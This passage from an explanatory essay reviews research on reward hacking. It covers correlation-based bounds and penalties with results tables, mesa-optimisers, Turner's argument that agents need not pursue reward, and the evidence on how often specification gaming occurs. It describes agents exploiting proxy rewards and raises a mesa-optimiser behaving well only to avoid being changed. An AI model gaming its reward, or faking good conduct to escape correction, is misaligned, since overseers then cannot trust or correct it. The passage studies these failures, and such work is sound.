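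Laidlaw and colleagues build their definition of reward hacking on this kind of correlation. They start from a base policy, such as normal human driving, and require the proxy to have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions of that policy. Hacking occurs if an agent trained on the proxy ends up with less true return than the base policy. They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

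Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how differently the agent spends its time under the new policy than under the base policy, and it grows quickly if the agent spends a lot of time where it would rarely go under the base policy.

In the three-state example, the policy that always moves on spends one step in 102 in the intermediate state. An agent that always stays there has a χ² of 101. Its proxy gain is about 0.40 and the square root is about 0.60, so the formula guarantees only that the true return falls by no more than about 0.20 standard deviations, which is almost exactly how much it falls.

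Based on this formula, Laidlaw and colleagues subtracted a penalty for χ² from the proxy reward during training. They tested the method in the simulators from the 2022 study and in a gridworld where a robot has to water tomatoes. In the gridworld, the proxy also rewarded the robot for standing in a sprinkler, which made all the tomatoes appear watered. The table shows the median true return of five training runs.

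| Environment | Base policy | Trained on proxy alone | Trained on proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty prevented reward hacking in all four environments, and in three the agent did nearly as well as, or better than, one trained on the true reward. In the epidemic it improved only slightly on the base policy. Chatbot training commonly penalises changes in the probability of each action instead. With the usual form of that penalty, the epidemic and diabetes agents did little or no better than the base policy. Small changes in each action can add up to a large change in where the agent ends up.

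These are best cases, because the table uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true return. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that nobody could choose the penalty strength this way in practice, where the true reward is unknown. Their own method assumes a value for r and trains the agent against the worst reward function that has this correlation with the proxy. It does better than the earlier method in the worst case, as expected, and about as well on the true reward. But they also have to guess r. They tried several values and picked the one with the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for diabetes, and they concede that there is no principled way to choose.

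Both guarantees cover only behaviour that the base policy sometimes shows. A correlation measured on ordinary boat races gives no information about a lagoon that no ordinary racer enters, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. Liu and colleagues excluded episodes that entered such unknown territory from their worst-case scores and separately reported how much time agents spent there. For a game like CoastRunners, which people can already play well, keeping an agent close to human play might be a good trade-off. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that stayed close to a random policy would avoid exploits but almost never reach the key.

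### A goal inside the network

The results so far compare policies by their returns, regardless of how the agent works internally, so they don't explain why an agent trained with a correct reward would pursue something else, as in the CoinRun experiments. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, offers an explanation.

Training searches through possible networks for one that earns a high return. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the resulting network may itself carry out a search, comparing possible plans and choosing the one that scores best on an objective represented inside the network. They call such a network a mesa-optimiser and its internal objective the mesa-objective. Training selects networks by their behaviour, not directly by this objective, so the CoinRun training levels could not have weeded out a network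 that aimed for the right-hand wall.

Training might favour such networks because a varied task is hard to master with a fixed set of responses, while a compact procedure for making plans could cover many situations. Such a network would also be more dangerous than one that has learned bad habits, because it could make competent new plans for the wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues add that a mesa-optimiser that understood its training might behave well just to avoid being changed.

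One reply is that a network can act as if it had a goal without doing any internal search. It may have learned many separate responses, such as "jump at a pit" and "otherwise go right", which together look like the pursuit of a goal on familiar levels. The CoinRun result is therefore not evidence of internal search.

A better test would be to find where a network appears to represent its target, replace that target with a new one, and see whether the agent immediately takes efficient routes to it in unfamiliar mazes. If it did, an internal planner would be the natural explanation. Mini and colleagues did part of this by steering their mouse, but their limited control over it fits a network with learned tendencies to move in certain directions better than a general planner.

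### Whether agents want reward

Alex Turner, who also worked on the mouse experiments, argued in his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* that reward is what the training procedure uses to change a reinforcement learning agent, and that the agent need not care about it. He was questioning the common assumption that such an agent tries to maximise its reward.

His argument is easiest to follow for policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. After an action, a simple version of the update is

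change in weights = learning rate × advantage × direction that makes the action more likely

The advantage measures how much better an action turned out than expected. Reward affects the update only through this number, which the network that chooses the actions never receives as input. A positive advantage strengthens whatever in the network led to the action. If that action was moving towards a yellow shape, the network becomes more likely to move towards yellow shapes. The update can do this without the network representing reward or having it as a goal. Turner also noted that an agent is not reinforced for an action it has never tried, so a hidden button that gives enormous reward has no effect on the training of an agent that has never pressed it.

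This correctly describes the update and explains why agents in the same game can end up with different habits. Replies to it question how widely it applies. A DQN agent picks the action with the highest predicted return, and other agents use a learned model of reward to plan ahead. Both kinds choose actions by estimating reward, although their estimates may be wrong in new situations. An agent with enough knowledge might also come to pursue reward deliberately, because this would do well in every training situation, including those where a simpler goal fails. *Scheming AIs* treats such reward-seeking models as one of several possible results of training.

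For many of the game cases, the dispute makes no practical difference. Once the boat has found the lagoon often enough, training will reinforce circling there whether or not the agent's goal is to score points. Turner's argument also does not weaken the hackability theorem, in which "optimising" means only that training tends to move towards policies with more proxy return.

The disagreement matters in new situations, where the evidence is easy to misread. When the CoinRun agent runs past a coin, it might be pursuing something other than reward, or it might be pursuing reward and wrongly expecting it at the end of the level. The experiment with the passable wall is more informative because the agent kept running past the point where its critic predicted the most reward. This favours Turner's view, but the agent was small and had no way to learn what a reward was.

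An agent that understands language could provide a stronger test. Researchers could tell it that, because of an error, the program calculating its reward now rewards something that its user plainly doesn't want and that training never rewarded. An agent that wants reward should do this at the first opportunity, unlike an agent with only trained habits or a different goal. The multiple-choice questions of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues are close to this test but inconclusive, because the models could have taken what they were told about the grader as a hint.

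### From games to other systems

People often cite the boat and similar cases as warnings about AI in general. The best reason to take them seriously is that the same failure occurs with very different methods. An evolution strategy found the bait-and-jump trick in Q*bert, two unrelated learning algorithms went back and forth on the gridworld boat track, and Murphy's Tetris program, which learned no policy, paused the game. Pan and colleagues got similar results in simulators unrelated to games. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in language models, where a high proxy reward accompanies real quality early in training but later comes from superficial features. The hackability theorem also applies to any finite environment, whether or not it is a game.

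The examples are much weaker evidence of how often this happens. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 anecdotes, 16 of them told first-hand for the first time, from the work of more than 100 researchers. They checked the accounts carefully and conclude that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace" in modern AI. But they collected only surprising cases and did not count the agents that did what their designers wanted.

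The public list of specification gaming has about 70 examples, but its length depends on both how often agents go wrong and how often researchers report it, so we can't infer the failure rate from the list alone. If researchers trained 100,000 agents, they would produce a list of 100 cases if one agent in a thousand went strikingly wrong and they reported every case, or if one in ten did and they reported only one case in a hundred.

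The rates researchers have measured don't fill this gap, because Pan and colleagues wrote their nine proxies to be faulty and Karwowski and colleagues drew their rewards at random. Skalse and colleagues grant that reward hacking in ordinary practice has so far usually been avoidable with some care. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that the behaviour in known examples is typically unintended but benign.

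Many of the failures were also easy to fix. One extra condition removed the hallucinated Oracle, a higher threshold got the Pokémon agent away from the flowers, and moving the coin in 2 percent of levels did much to correct the CoinRun agent's behavior. This is evidence against seeing the cases as signs of an intractable problem. However, all of these repairs came after someone had watched the agent play and understood what was wrong, which is easy to do in a game. The repairs also did not always prevent further exploits. The Road Runner agent got around its first Blocker, and the StarCraft agents went on to break the simulator after the developers had patched the shield exploit.

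To learn how common such failures are, researchers would have to sample reward functions in real use before anyone knows whether they contain loopholes, train agents of several sizes on each one, and publish every result. Testing several sizes matters because, given the sudden drops that Pan and colleagues found, a reward that looks harmless with a small network could still fail with a larger one.
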